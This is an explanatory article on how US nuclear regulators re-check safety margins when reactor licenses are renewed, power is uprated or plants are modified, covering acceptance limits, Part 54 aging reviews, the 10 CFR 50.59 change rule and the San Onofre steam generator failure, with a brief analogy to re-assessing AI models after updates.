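# Nuclear license renewal and power uprates: how regulators check that safety margins still hold

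## What a reactor license certifies and what margin means

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses and inspects commercial nuclear power reactors in the United States. A reactor's first license lasts for up to 40 years and limits its heat output. Owners can apply to extend the license from 40 years to 60 (license renewal), extend it again from 60 to 80 (subsequent license renewal), or raise the heat limit (a power uprate). By January 2022, the NRC had renewed the licenses of 94 reactors, six of which had also received the second extension, according to its *Backgrounder on Reactor License Renewal*.

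For each of these changes, the owner must show again that the plant stays within its safety limits under the new conditions. We call this re-certification. In every case, the owner demonstrates some things again and the NRC takes others as given. Re-certification interests people who assess AI models because developers keep changing models after release, so an assessment of an earlier version may not hold for a later one. Nuclear regulators have long had to decide which parts of an old safety case to reopen after a change, and some of that experience may carry over to AI.

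### How a light-water reactor makes power

The commercial reactors now running in the United States are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. The fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets stacked inside long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. The core holds tens of thousands of these tubes. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the fragments heat the pellet, the heat passes through the cladding into the water, and steam turns a turbine. In a boiling-water reactor, the steam forms around the fuel. In a pressurized-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water around the fuel liquid, and that water heats a separate loop, where the steam forms.

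Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive. Their decay releases heat at several percent of full power just after shutdown and at a falling rate for years. Much of reactor safety engineering aims to keep water on the fuel after shutdown.

Several barriers stand between the radioactive fragments and the public. The cladding seals in the fragments and the gases that seep out of the pellets. The pressure vessel, a thick steel vessel around the core, and its attached pipes hold the cooling water and any radioactive material that has leaked into it from the fuel. The containment, a strong, leak-tight structure around the vessel, holds back steam and radioactive material that escape from the vessel or its pipes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ties the most important safety margins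 to these barriers and counts the pellet as one of them. Its *Safety margins of operating reactors* (2003) lists the quantities to watch: the temperature, strain and oxidation of the cladding; the pressure and stress in the cooling system and the condition of its metal; and the pressure and temperature in the containment.

### Design-basis accidents

A reactor license rests on calculation because nobody can test a power plant by breaking its main coolant pipe. The calculations cover a set of design-basis accidents. The NRC glossary entry *Design-basis accident* defines one as a postulated accident that a plant must withstand without losing the equipment needed to protect the public. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) describes these accidents as well-defined scenarios, chosen to envelop many milder ones and sorted into classes by how often engineers expect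 them. Each class has its own acceptance limits, which are regulatory values that a calculated or measured quantity may not exceed. Regulators set these limits short of the point of failure.

The loss-of-coolant accident is the standard example. A pipe breaks, and water leaves the reactor faster than the normal make-up system can replace it. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel still produces decay heat, and the cladding heats up as the water around it drains away. Then the emergency core cooling system (ECCS) injects water, the temperature peaks, and the core cools. In the worst break on the list, the largest pipe is completely severed and water pours from both ends.

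Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, the calculated result must satisfy five conditions:

- The cladding may not get hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).
- Oxidation may nowhere consume more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness.
- The hydrogen that forms when cladding reacts with water or steam may not exceed 1 percent of what would form if all the metal around the fuel reacted.
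- The core must keep a shape that water can still cool.
- Cooling must continue for as long as the decay heat requires.

The analyst must model breaks of enough different sizes and locations to be confident of having included the most severe. The analyst may use either of two methods. The first is a realistic model, which the analyst compares with experiments and whose uncertainty the analyst estimates; the results must then stay within the limits with high probability. The second is a model with the features required by Appendix K in the Code of Federal Regulations, which make the results deliberately pessimistic. Appendix K also requires the analyst to use the distribution of power in the core that gives the most severe consequences across all the breaks and equipment failures under study.

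For accidents, a license certifies that an accepted method of calculation, using stated assumptions about the plant, gives results inside the acceptance limits for a fixed list of accidents. The assumptions matter as much as the method, and the owner has to keep the plant in line with them. The owner's full set of obligations is the plant's current licensing basis, which the NRC's *Additional Information on Orientation* defines as the NRC requirements that apply to the plant plus the owner's written commitments, including every change to those commitments over the life of the license.

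### The two parts of margin

People in the field use "safety margin" for more than one kind of gap, and the OECD calls the term fuzzy. The IAEA's natural definition is the gap between the value at which a component fails and the actual value in the plant. Because engineers often know neither number precisely, the IAEA uses a practical definition instead, the gap between the calculated value and the acceptance limit. Other analysts use the term for the gap between the acceptance limit and the point at which a barrier stops working.

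These two gaps behave differently, so they need separate names. The margin below the limit is the gap between the calculated value and the acceptance limit, and the margin beyond the limit is the gap between the acceptance limit and failure.

Suppose the owner of a hypothetical plant calculates that the peak cladding temperature in the worst loss-of-coolant accident would be 1,900°F before a change and 2,050°F after it. The acceptance limit stays at 2,200°F, so the margin below it halves, from 300°F to 150°F. Both results are equally acceptable under the regulation. Approval therefore shows that the plant meets its limits, but not that its margin is unchanged.

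It is debatable whether losing 150°F of margin makes the plant less safe. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency explains that regulators set acceptance limits conservatively because nobody knows exactly where damage begins. A plant at 2,050°F still has all the margin between the limit and the point where damage begins, and one can fairly regard the margin below the limit as the owner's to use. The IAEA takes roughly this view. It says that better analysis or equipment can increase margin and that the owner may use some of the increase to get more out of the plant, though a regulator may also require a minimum margin.

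The concern on the other side is that the 2,050°F estimate may be inaccurate. If it is a realistic estimate that could be wrong by 100°F in either direction, the plant is still clear of the limit. If it could be wrong by 200°F, the true temperature could be over the limit, and the analysis would fail the requirement of high probability. At 1,900°F, either error would be harmless. (These figures are invented too.) The margin below the limit absorbs errors in the calculation, so its value depends on how large those errors might be, and halving it does not necessarily double the risk.

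The NRC tracks some of this movement. An owner who changes the accident model, or finds an error in it, must estimate the effect on peak cladding temperature and report it at least once a year. If the effect exceeds 50°F, the owner must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. Effects add up regardless of sign, so a correction of 30°F upward and another of 30°F downward count as 60°F. But this reporting requirement concerns the model and does not set a minimum margin.

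The margin beyond the limit is harder to determine because no specific part breaks at 2,200°F. Hot zirconium reacts with steam and turns brittle, and brittle tubes may shatter when cold water reaches them, leaving debris that water cannot easily cool. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026) traces the history of the American rules and finds that the temperature and oxidation limits began as surrogates for a core that water can still cool. The IAEA likewise notes that a calculated temperature of 1,200°C leaves no margin below the limit but does not necessarily mean that the fuel has lost its coolable shape.

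This second distance can also shrink, or turn out to be smaller than people thought, even if the plant doesn't change. After research identified new ways in which cladding becomes brittle during a loss-of-coolant accident, the NRC sought to revise the limits through a proposed rule, *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*. Mark Edward Leyse, a member of the public, had petitioned in 2009, arguing that several existing rules, including the 2,200°F limit, were not conservative enough. NRC staff examined his claim in *Technical Safety Analysis of PRM-50-93/95*. The regulation in force in July 2026 still included the 2,200°F limit.

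Overall margin has several components, as Viktorov points out in *Safety margins in deterministic safety analysis*, and one of them can be pessimism in the method of calculation. A pessimistic method gives a higher temperature than a real accident would produce. Replacing it with a realistic one lowers the calculated value without any change to the plant. The IAEA knows of several cases in which better computer models could allow more power under the same acceptance limits. Suppose a new method lowered the invented plant's calculated temperature from 1,900°F to 1,750°F, and the owner then raised the power until the calculation gave 1,900°F again. The calculated margin below the limit would be the same as before, but the plant would be running closer to damage.

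### Where the 40 years came from

The 40-year term is a different kind of limit from 2,200°F because it was not based on a study of wear. The NRC says plainly that the term had no basis in safety, technical or environmental factors.

The 40-year limit dates from the end of a government monopoly. According to an NRC history, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 left no room for private commercial use of nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to run reactors under license, so Congress had to decide how long a license should last. An early draft set the term at 25 years, according to a legal memorandum from the law firm Hopkins & Sutter (1990). The Justice Department and the electric cooperatives wanted 20 years for antitrust reasons, presumably because a long license would give private utilities a long hold on the new technology. The utilities wanted a longer term to be sure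 of paying off their plants. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant License Renewal* (1991), which introduced the first renewal rule, describes the 40-year limit as a compromise, although it was twice what the Justice Department wanted. Congress borrowed the fixed term with a right to seek renewal from the Communications Act of 1934, which governed radio stations. According to the NRC, Congress chose 40 years because customers' rates typically paid off a power plant in about that time.

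Hopkins & Sutter record, however, that the congressional committee lengthened the term after testimony on the likely useful life of a reactor, as well as on how quickly its owners could write off the cost. But no American utility had yet run a commercial power reactor in 1954, so an estimate of useful life can hardly have been more than a planning figure for the accounts.

Congress had set no license term for many of the older plants. Until 1970, power reactors received their licenses as research and development facilities, under a section of the Act with no time limit. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, extended the 40-year term to them by regulation in 1956. Hopkins & Sutter counted about 64 reactors with research and development licenses, out of some 109 operating licenses. A newer set of licensing rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Duration of operating licenses*,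 keeps the 40-year maximum and provides for a shorter term if the NRC finds that the plant's useful life will be shorter than the term the applicant wants.

Engineers used the 40-year license term as the service life in their design calculations. They needed a service life to work out how often a pipe would heat up and cool down, or how many neutrons would strike the vessel wall. The NRC accepts that some systems and components may have been designed for a 40-year life for this reason. Congress chose the figure on financial and antitrust grounds, but it became an input to safety calculations. The NRC calls these calculations time-limited aging analyses, and the renewal rule requires owners to revisit them. A component does not suddenly become unsafe after 40 years, but the original calculation does not cover operation beyond that point.

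### Three ways a licensed plant changes

A plant can move away from the conditions assumed in its original calculations when it runs longer or at higher power, or when its owner modifies the equipment or the methods of analysis.

Steel, concrete and cable insulation deteriorate over longer service, so a barrier may withstand less than it did when new, even if the accident it faces is the same. Higher power affects the load on the barrier, because the reactor produces more decay heat after shutdown and calculated temperatures and pressures tend to move toward their limits. How far they move depends on the uprate, which may be a small gain from better measurement or a large one that needs new equipment. A modification such as a new pump or a different fuel can move a result toward or away from its limit, while a new method of analysis changes only the calculated value. Owners may make some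 modifications without asking the NRC first, under 10 CFR 50.59, known as the change rule.

In practice these changes overlap. Other things being equal, a reactor at higher power sends more neutrons into its vessel each year, so an uprate speeds up the aging of the steel. It may also require new pumps and a new accident analysis. Regulators had begun to worry about such combinations by 1998, and in December 2003 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency set up an international group to study them. The concern was that several changes together might have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects, and might erode the original margins even while the plant met every requirement. The group also recognized that this would be hard to detect, because analysts calculate margins one accident scenario at a time, and those margins have no clear relationship to the safety of the plant as a whole, especially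 when an owner makes several large changes at once.

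## What license renewal requires to be shown again

License renewal deals with only one of these changes, longer service. An owner who wants another 20 years must show that aging will not stop certain parts from working as intended. The NRC takes the rest of the safety case as given, so the owner does not have to prove the whole plant safe again. The renewal rules are in Title 10, Part 54 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 54).

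### The two principles

The NRC's *Reactor License Renewal Process* lists two principles behind Part 54. The first is that ordinary regulation keeps every plant's current licensing basis adequate and will continue to do so during the renewed term. The possible exceptions are the effects of aging on certain equipment and perhaps a few other matters that affect safety only during that term. The second principle is that the current licensing basis continues to apply throughout the renewed term.

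The NRC's commissioners defended the first principle in *Nuclear Power Plant License Renewal; Revisions* (1995) by arguing that the agency should deal with existing safety problems right away rather than wait for a renewal application. For example, a flood wall that is too low is as dangerous in year 39 as in year 41. Renewal, they reasoned, has to cover only problems that arise because the plant runs longer. They concluded that aging was probably the only such issue common to all plants.

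This reasoning depends on ordinary regulation finding the low flood wall, but the renewal review does not test whether it will.

### Why the NRC rewrote the rule in 1995

The first version of Part 54, from 1991, focused on "age-related degradation unique to license renewal". Owners and NRC staff struggled to apply the phrase, which might have covered nothing if read strictly. Steel corrodes in year 10 as well as in year 50, plants already had programs to control corrosion, and the NRC had identified no form of aging that might occur only after the first license ran out.

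Utilities pressed for a more workable rule. In November 1992 a law firm sent the NRC a paper with the views of Northern States Power, a Minnesota utility, and more than 180 people attended a public workshop in September 1993. The revised rule took effect in June 1995. It dropped the troublesome phrase and shifted the review from the mechanisms of aging to its effects. An owner had to make sure that thinning would not keep a pipe from performing its function, but no longer had to identify every process that might cause the thinning.

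The revision also shortened the list of equipment. The 1991 rule had covered all equipment with an operating limit in the plant's technical specifications, the operating rules attached to its license. That included weather instruments and earthquake monitors, which have little direct bearing on public safety.

Public Citizen, an advocacy group, objected that no new understanding of reactor aging had prompted the change. The NRC answered that it now understood better that aging is a continuous process with no technical link to the length of a license. Public Citizen was at least partly right about the motive, since the commissioners had asked in 1993 for a stable and predictable process that would let utilities plan. But the NRC's objection to the word "unique" is valid regardless of the motive.

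### Which parts the owner must review

The owner first decides which equipment falls within the rule. Part 54 covers:

- safety-related equipment, such as the systems that shut the reactor down and cool it in an accident;
- other equipment whose failure could stop safety-related equipment from working;
- equipment that the owner relies on to comply with five particular regulations, which deal with fire, electrical equipment in accident conditions, sudden cooling of a pressurized vessel, failure of the reactor to shut down on demand, and loss of alternating-current power.

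The owner selects from this equipment the structures and components that are both passive and long-lived. A passive part does its job without moving or changing its configuration or properties. A long-lived part is one the owner does not replace on a fixed schedule. The reactor vessel, steam generators, piping and supports all qualify. Some components are partly passive. For example, a pump's casing holds pressure without moving, so the owner reviews it but not the rotor inside.

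The NRC leaves out active parts because their decline is easier to see. A worn pump delivers less water, vibrates more or fails to start in a routine test. A separate regulation, the maintenance rule, also requires owners to monitor whether their maintenance is working. The NRC's 2026 proposal to amend Part 54, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, explains that passive parts generally lack easily monitored signs of their condition. A pipe wall, for example, can lose much of its thickness with no obvious change in the flow.

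Passive parts usually prove more reliable than active ones, and they often count for little in probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate how often combinations of failures would damage the core. The review still concentrates on them because their future performance is the hardest to judge from their past. The NRC's reasoning is that a good record does not guarantee performance over longer periods, since new kinds of deterioration may appear or known ones may speed up.

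The NRC also limits how far an owner must search for relevant equipment. In 1995, some commenters feared that the search would spread into second-, third- and fourth-level support systems. The NRC replied that an owner need not consider hypothetical failures arising from links between systems if those links lie outside the current licensing basis and no such failure has ever happened. This keeps the search finite, but an unrecognized dependence between two systems can remain undetected when the license is renewed.

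### One buried pipe

A hypothetical plant has a buried carbon-steel pipe carrying river water to the heat exchangers that remove decay heat after a shutdown. The pipe is in scope for license renewal because it belongs to a safety system. A buried fire main beside it is in scope because of the fire regulation. A storm drain for the parking lot is out of scope unless its failure could disable safety equipment.

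Next the owner names the pipe's intended function, the job that put it in scope, which is to hold pressure and deliver water. The pipe has no moving parts and the owner does not replace it on a schedule, so it needs an aging management review.

In that review, the owner works out what could happen to the metal. Damp soil can corrode the outside wherever the coating has failed, and river water can corrode the inside or clog it with silt. The two surfaces need different aging management programs. Joule Post's *25 US Nuclear Reactors Now Hold 80-Year Licenses After 16 Won Approval* (2026) describes such a program as covering a specific combination of material, environment and aging effect.

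The NRC's standard program for the outside of buried pipe combines prevention with inspection. The owner maintains the coating, keeps sharp rock out of the surrounding fill and applies a small electric current that suppresses corrosion. The owner also periodically digs up sample lengths, examines the coating and measures the wall where the metal has corroded. If the wall is too thin or will become so before the next inspection, the owner repairs or replaces that length and digs in more places.

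The original design may also include a calculation, called a time-limited aging analysis, that the wall would outlast 40 years of corrosion. The owner must show that this analysis already covers the longer term, redo it, or manage the corrosion through a program. The owner also adds a summary of the program to the plant's final safety analysis report, the standing description of the plant and its safety case. NRC inspectors check that the owner is doing what it promised in the application.

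Suppose the wall of a buried pipe was 0.50 inches thick when new and needs to be 0.30 inches thick to hold pressure. In year 40 the owner digs up one length and measures 0.42 inches. That length has lost 0.002 inches a year, and at that rate its wall will be 0.34 inches thick in year 80. But if another length, still underground, has been corroding twice as fast, its wall is now 0.34 inches thick and will reach 0.30 inches in year 50. The measurements are a reliable guide to the whole pipe only to the extent that the excavated lengths represent the rest. An owner with poor coatings or no protective current therefore has to dig more often.

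### The catalogues of accepted programs

Owners can draw their programs for managing aging from the NRC's Generic Aging Lessons Learned (GALL) report. It lists combinations of component, material and environment, the aging effects to expect from each, and a program that the NRC staff accept for managing those effects. According to the NRC, the report also identifies which existing programs are adequate as they stand and which need strengthening for renewal. It grew out of a 1996 compilation of plant experience. A second report, GALL-SLR, was published in July 2017 and covers operation from 60 to 80 years.

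Each standard program has ten elements, including what to inspect, how to detect the aging effect, what results are acceptable, and what to do when a result is not. An owner whose program matches the catalogue can say so, and the staff check the match instead of reviewing the method from scratch. An owner whose program differs from the catalogue must justify the difference.

The catalogues help owners improve their programs by learning from problems at other plants, but they can also spread mistakes. If the NRC sets an inspection interval too long, every owner who adopts it will inspect too late. Partly for this reason, the NRC expects owners with renewed licenses to keep reviewing operating experience and to strengthen their programs when they find a weakness.

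### What "reasonable assurance" means

To approve a renewal, the NRC must find "reasonable assurance" that the owner will manage the effects of aging well enough for the parts under review to keep working as the current licensing basis requires. If the owner has not yet started a program to do this, the NRC can accept as evidence a commitment to start it before the extra years of operation begin.

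Part 54 attaches no probability to "reasonable assurance." In a 2009 decision on the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, the commissioners declined to equate it with 95 percent confidence or any other percentage, and tied it instead to sound technical judgment and compliance with the regulations. The standard therefore has no numerical cutoff like the 2,200°F limit, and two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a sampling plan for buried pipes is good enough.

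According to the NRC, aging management ensures that deterioration will be found and addressed before it threatens safety, not that a plant will run to the end of its renewed term. The finding is therefore not a forecast that the parts will last. If the pipe in the example failed an inspection in year 50 and the owner replaced it or closed the plant, that would not show that the NRC had been wrong to renew the license.

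### Leaving the original design closed

To renew a license, the owner must show, for example, that a buried pipe will keep delivering the flow the design requires. In the renewal review, regulators do not consider whether the plant would get a license if a company proposed it today, so they do not examine whether it should have a second pipe or whether two pipes run so close together that one earthquake could break both.

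Much of Europe instead handles long operation through periodic safety reviews, which the IAEA recommends about every ten years. IAEA guidance divides the review into 14 subjects, including the plant's design, the actual condition of its equipment, its accident analyses, external hazards and how its owner runs it. Reviewers compare the plant with current standards as well as its own license, then look for reasonable improvements. Since a 2014 amendment, European Union law has required a reassessment at least every ten years.

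A French reactor's authorization has no fixed end date, but the owner must complete a review every ten years. The fourth review of France's 32 reactors of 900 megawatts, its oldest operating type, covers operation beyond 40 years. The national utility, EDF, had to compare these reactors with the objectives for a much newer design, the European Pressurized Reactor, and bring them closer to that design. In February 2021 the French nuclear safety authority, ASN, set the conditions for continued operation. Among other things, EDF must provide a way to remove heat from the containment after a core melts without venting gas to the outside, and a way to spread and cool molten fuel so that it does not melt through the concrete base. Each reactor also gets its own review.

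The French 900-megawatt reactors are based on an American Westinghouse design with three cooling loops. The Surry and North Anna plants in Virginia also have three-loop Westinghouse reactors, and both are licensed to run for 80 years. Part 54 did not require their owner to consider measures against molten fuel or to compare either plant with a newer design.

The NRC answers that it oversees plants continuously rather than waiting for a ten-year review. Inspectors work at every plant, and the agency can order a change at any time. The current licensing basis also changes as new requirements are added. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the NRC ordered owners to provide portable equipment for cooling the fuel and told them to reassess earthquake and flood hazards with current methods. These measures applied to every plant, regardless of when its license was due to expire.

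That episode supports the NRC's claim that it can reopen an old assumption outside renewal. It is weaker evidence that the agency will do so unprompted, because it acted after a triple meltdown. The NRC's backfit rule also limits the changes it can require. Unless a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public or for compliance with existing requirements, the agency must generally show that it would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. Each proposed change must pass this test on its own. No step requires an owner to consider all the differences between an old plant and current standards together, though several small ones might look worse in combination.

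Periodic review has drawbacks too. It takes a lot of engineering work, and the French program began in 2019 and runs into the 2030s, so some reactors wait years for improvements that others already have. Regulators ask only for what is reasonably practicable, so old plants do not have to meet every modern standard. Severe accidents are too rare for the record to show which system prevents more of them, but the two systems do differ in what they make people look for. A periodic review would at least require people to consider the low flood wall on a fixed date, whereas in a renewal review under Part 54 it would come up only if someone noticed it.

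### How many reactors have renewed licenses

Nearly all of the 94 commercial reactors in the United States have received a first license extension, according to the Department of Energy's *THE 80 CLUB* (2026). (The NRC had also counted 94 renewals by January 2022, but the matching number is a coincidence because its count included reactors that have closed.) The two reactors at Diablo Canyon in California are among the latest to be renewed, with licenses that date from April 2026 and run to 2044 and 2045.

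As of June 2026, the Department of Energy counted 25 reactors at 13 plants with a second license extension, which allows them to run for 80 years. Joule Post gave the same total on November 27 and reported that 16 of the 25 approvals had come in the 18 months to June. But no American power reactor still in service has yet completed 60 years, since the oldest started up in 1969.

### The proposal for 40-year renewals

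The rule proposed in July 2026 would raise the maximum renewal term from 20 years to 40. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, had directed the NRC to reconsider the term and extend it as appropriate based on technological and safety data.

The 20-year limit on renewal terms had a technical purpose, unlike the 40-year limit on original licenses. In 1991 the NRC described the renewal term as "a useful opportunity to validate and reassess" what people understood about aging, and said it might revisit the limit after gaining experience. The NRC now considers that experience sufficient. Most American reactors have passed 40 years, inspections have confirmed that owners find and fix aging problems in good time, and the agency has found no fundamental gap in the understanding of aging that owners could not manage.

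For a first renewal this is a fairly modest step, because existing guidance already covers operation to year 80. The proposal would also let a plant now between years 40 and 60 apply for a term ending in year 100, and one between years 60 and 80 apply for a term ending in year 120. Because GALL-SLR covers operation only to year 80, the NRC would expect applicants seeking to operate longer to consider whether they must supplement the guidance, and it has drafted interim advice for its staff. Experience from years 40 to 57 is good evidence that aging management programs can work, but much weaker evidence of how concrete or cable insulation will behave in year 110.

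The longer term also requires a different kind of license. At present, a renewed license replaces the old one immediately and includes the years still left on it. Renewal adds up to 20 years, and an owner may not apply with more than 20 years left, so the new license never exceeds the 40-year maximum in the Atomic Energy Act. With a 40-year extension, even one leftover year would exceed that limit. The NRC therefore proposes a "tack-on" license, which would take effect only when the old one ends.

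Today the conditions of a renewed license bind the owner at once, including promises to start new aging management programs before the extra years begin. A tack-on license would not take effect until those years begin, so its conditions could not bind the owner to start the programs beforehand. The NRC is considering other ways to secure those promises and asked the public for suggestions. The NRC would also require the owner to update the tack-on license before it takes effect.

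The proposal would also drop the 20-year limit on early applications. The NRC introduced that limit so that a plant would have enough operating history to reveal aging problems before its owner applied. It now argues that experience at similar plants can make up for a shorter history, and it has already granted several exemptions on that basis. Together, the two changes would let the owner of a five-year-old reactor seek permission to run it until year 80. Experience elsewhere might not help much with a new design that uses unfamiliar materials. The NRC says an applicant with such a design would have to explain how it will deal with the uncertainties.

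Owners could also propose risk-based criteria for deciding which parts need an aging review, but the NRC would not let them drop passive parts merely because those parts have been reliable so far. Its reason is again that aging may take new forms or speed up. That is also a reason to keep checking assumptions about aging on a regular schedule, yet the same proposal would double the time between checks.

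The attorneys general of 11 states asked the NRC to withdraw the longer terms in *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), filed August 31. Their main complaint is that renewal gives people who live near a plant a chance to be heard, and a 40-year term would lock in the decision for a generation or more. They also argue that an aging fleet is more likely to leak without proper maintenance and oversight, and that longer operation produces more spent fuel, which the country has no permanent place to store.

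The complaint about participation is hard to dispute, since fewer renewals mean fewer chances to contest one. On aging, the attorneys general offer no evidence that 20 years is the right interval or that 40 is too long. Inspections and aging management programs would continue whatever the length of the license, so their point about maintenance does not settle the matter. With a longer license, the owner would less often have to assemble the whole case on aging and submit it for approval.

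The comment period closed on August 31. *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported that a final rule was due in December. The NRC had not published one by December 5, so the 20-year limit still applied.

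## Changes an operator may approve for itself

Between license renewals, which are 20 years apart, owners change their plants every week by replacing valves, rewriting procedures and correcting calculations. They make most of these changes without asking the NRC, under conditions set by the change rule, 10 CFR 50.59. The owner decides whether a change meets those conditions, records the result and, if it does, goes ahead.

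Before applying the rule, the owner must establish that a change is safe through ordinary engineering, which separate quality-assurance regulations govern. The rule's criteria test only whether the change might upset the basis on which the NRC licensed the plant. If it might, the owner must obtain a license amendment before making the change. That process involves a review by NRC staff, public notice and an opportunity to request a hearing.

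### The eight criteria

The owner first screens the change. A change needs no further evaluation if it does not affect what equipment is designed to do, how the plant controls that equipment, or the analyses showing that the equipment will work. Owners carry out about 475 screenings per reactor per year but only about five full evaluations, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014).

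In a full evaluation, the owner compares the change with the plant's final safety analysis report. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the owner needs an amendment if the change requires new technical specifications or would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report already covers;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
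- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of a malfunction;
- make possible an accident of a different type from any in the report;
- make possible a malfunction with a different result from any in the report;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold back radioactive material;
- depart from a method of analysis that the report describes.

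The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), which introduced the current wording, leaves the first two criteria largely to judgment. An increase in accident frequency is more than minimal only if the owner can distinguish it from the existing uncertainty and attribute it to the change. Equipment generally passes if it still meets its design requirements, such as the earthquake loads it must withstand. A new type of accident counts only if it is credible under the assumptions of the original analysis, which excludes accidents that require several independent failures.

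Under the NRC's limit, a change may increase consequences, which here means radiation doses, by no more than 10 percent of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. For some accidents, the new dose must also stay within a lower guideline value that NRC reviewers use.

### One change that passes and one that fails

The NRC illustrated the dose criterion with an accident in which workers damage fuel while handling it. For a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area, the regulatory limit is 300 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the thyroid, and the guideline value is 75 rem.

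At one plant, a change would raise the calculated dose from 50 to 70 rem. The original dose is 250 rem below the limit, and the owner may add up to a tenth of that gap, or 25 rem. The owner can make the change without the regulator's approval because the increase is 20 rem and the resulting dose is below 75 rem.

At another plant, a change would raise the dose from 25 to 65 rem. The current dose is 275 rem below the limit, so the owner may approve an increase of up to 27.5 rem. This change would add 40 rem, so the owner must apply for an amendment, even though the final dose would be lower than at the first plant.

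The criterion therefore limits the size of each change more than the final result. If the second owner reached 65 rem through two unrelated changes, one adding 25 rem and a later one adding 15, both would pass, because the owner recalculates the allowance for each change. Where no lower guideline applies, seven changes that each used the full allowance would close just over half of the original gap, since 0.9^7 is about 0.48.

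In 1999, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the NRC's independent panel of technical experts, wrote that the 10 percent figure lacked sufficient justification, although NRC staff and the industry both accepted it. The committee also wanted a fuller discussion of how to manage incremental changes.

### Why the NRC dropped the "margin of safety" test

The change rule dates from 1962, and its older criteria were stricter as written. An owner needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", which, read literally, included any increase. The owner also needed it if a change reduced the "margin of safety as defined in the basis for any technical specification".

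The Millstone plant in Connecticut became a national story in 1996, after an engineer disclosed that the owner routinely moved one reactor's whole core into the spent-fuel pool during refueling, a practice the reactor's safety analysis did not cover. The disclosures drew attention to how owners elsewhere were applying the change rule, and it became clear that the NRC and the industry interpreted it differently. *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997) asked the NRC's commissioners to let the public comment on guidance clarifying the staff's position where industry practice differed from it.

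The margin test was especially hard to apply because the rule did not define "margin of safety" or specify what counted as the basis for a technical specification. A plant has margins at many levels, including spare equipment and allowances for instruments that drift. Almost any change reduces one of these margins slightly, and the NRC did not think it needed to review every reduction.

Under the industry's guidance, a change reduced the margin only if a result went beyond its acceptance limit. For example, if a plant's calculated cladding temperature rose from 1,900°F to 2,050°F against a limit of 2,200°F, the plant would have lost no margin under the guidance but 150°F on a literal reading.

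The NRC considered several alternatives. One was to require approval for any change to the inputs behind the technical specifications, but this would have given every assumed flow rate and temperature the force of a license condition. Another, which many commenters favored, was to drop the margin test and rely on the remaining criteria. The NRC declined, partly because technical specifications vary so much between plants. It adopted a version of a proposal from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, which tied the test to design limits for the barriers: the fuel cladding, the reactor's cooling system and the containment.

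In another of the NRC's examples, a plant's safety analysis report states that its backup pumps will deliver 700 gallons of water a minute to the steam generators after an accident, but tests show that they can now deliver only 500. The owner repeats the accident analysis by the same method, finds that 500 gallons a minute is enough to keep every barrier within its limits, and changes the figure in the report. The owner can keep the weaker pumps without a license amendment.

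If an owner corrects an error in a calculation of metal fatigue in the reactor's cooling pipes and finds that the result exceeds the limit, the owner cannot adopt a looser limit without NRC approval. The criterion for barrier limits has no allowance for minimal increases, and even tightening a limit requires NRC review.

The 1999 rule thus let owners use much of the margin below the barrier limits as they saw fit, while the NRC kept control of the limits. But an owner who could freely change the method of calculation could make the margin appear larger without changing the plant. The NRC therefore added the eighth criterion, calling control of methods essential given the flexibility it was granting elsewhere.

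An owner may still alter part of a method if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", where conservative means closer to the limit. If a revised method gave 1,950°F for the invented plant instead of 1,900°F, the owner could adopt it, but a revision that gave 1,750°F would need approval. An owner may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the intended application.

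### The San Onofre steam generators

The best-known failure involving the change rule occurred at San Onofre, a plant on the California coast owned mainly by Southern California Edison. Units 2 and 3 each had two steam generators, large heat exchangers in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water around them. The tubes also keep the reactor's radioactive water out of the steam.

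The original generators were wearing out, and Edison ordered replacements from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, a different tube alloy and redesigned bars to restrain vibration. Edison concluded that it needed amendments only for some related technical specifications, including the rules for inspecting and repairing tubes, and the NRC approved those in 2009. Edison installed the generators themselves under the change rule. Since 1989, 53 plants had replaced steam generators under the rule and six after an amendment.

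On January 31, 2012, after 11 months of operation, a tube in Unit 3 began to leak, and the operators shut the reactor down. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) puts the estimated dose to a member of the public at 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100. The more serious problem was that more than 100 tubes in Unit 3's steam generators had worn against one another. Eight later failed pressure tests, so they might have broken in some accidents. Unit 2 had two tubes with the same kind of wear, as well as unexpected wear where tubes rubbed against their supports.

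The tubes had worn because of fluid-elastic instability, in which fast-flowing steam and water make tubes vibrate more and more strongly. Mitsubishi's computer model had miscalculated the flow, so the generators had much less margin against this vibration than the designers thought. The bars also pressed too lightly on the tubes to stop them from moving in the plane of their U-shaped bends, so neighboring tubes struck each other.

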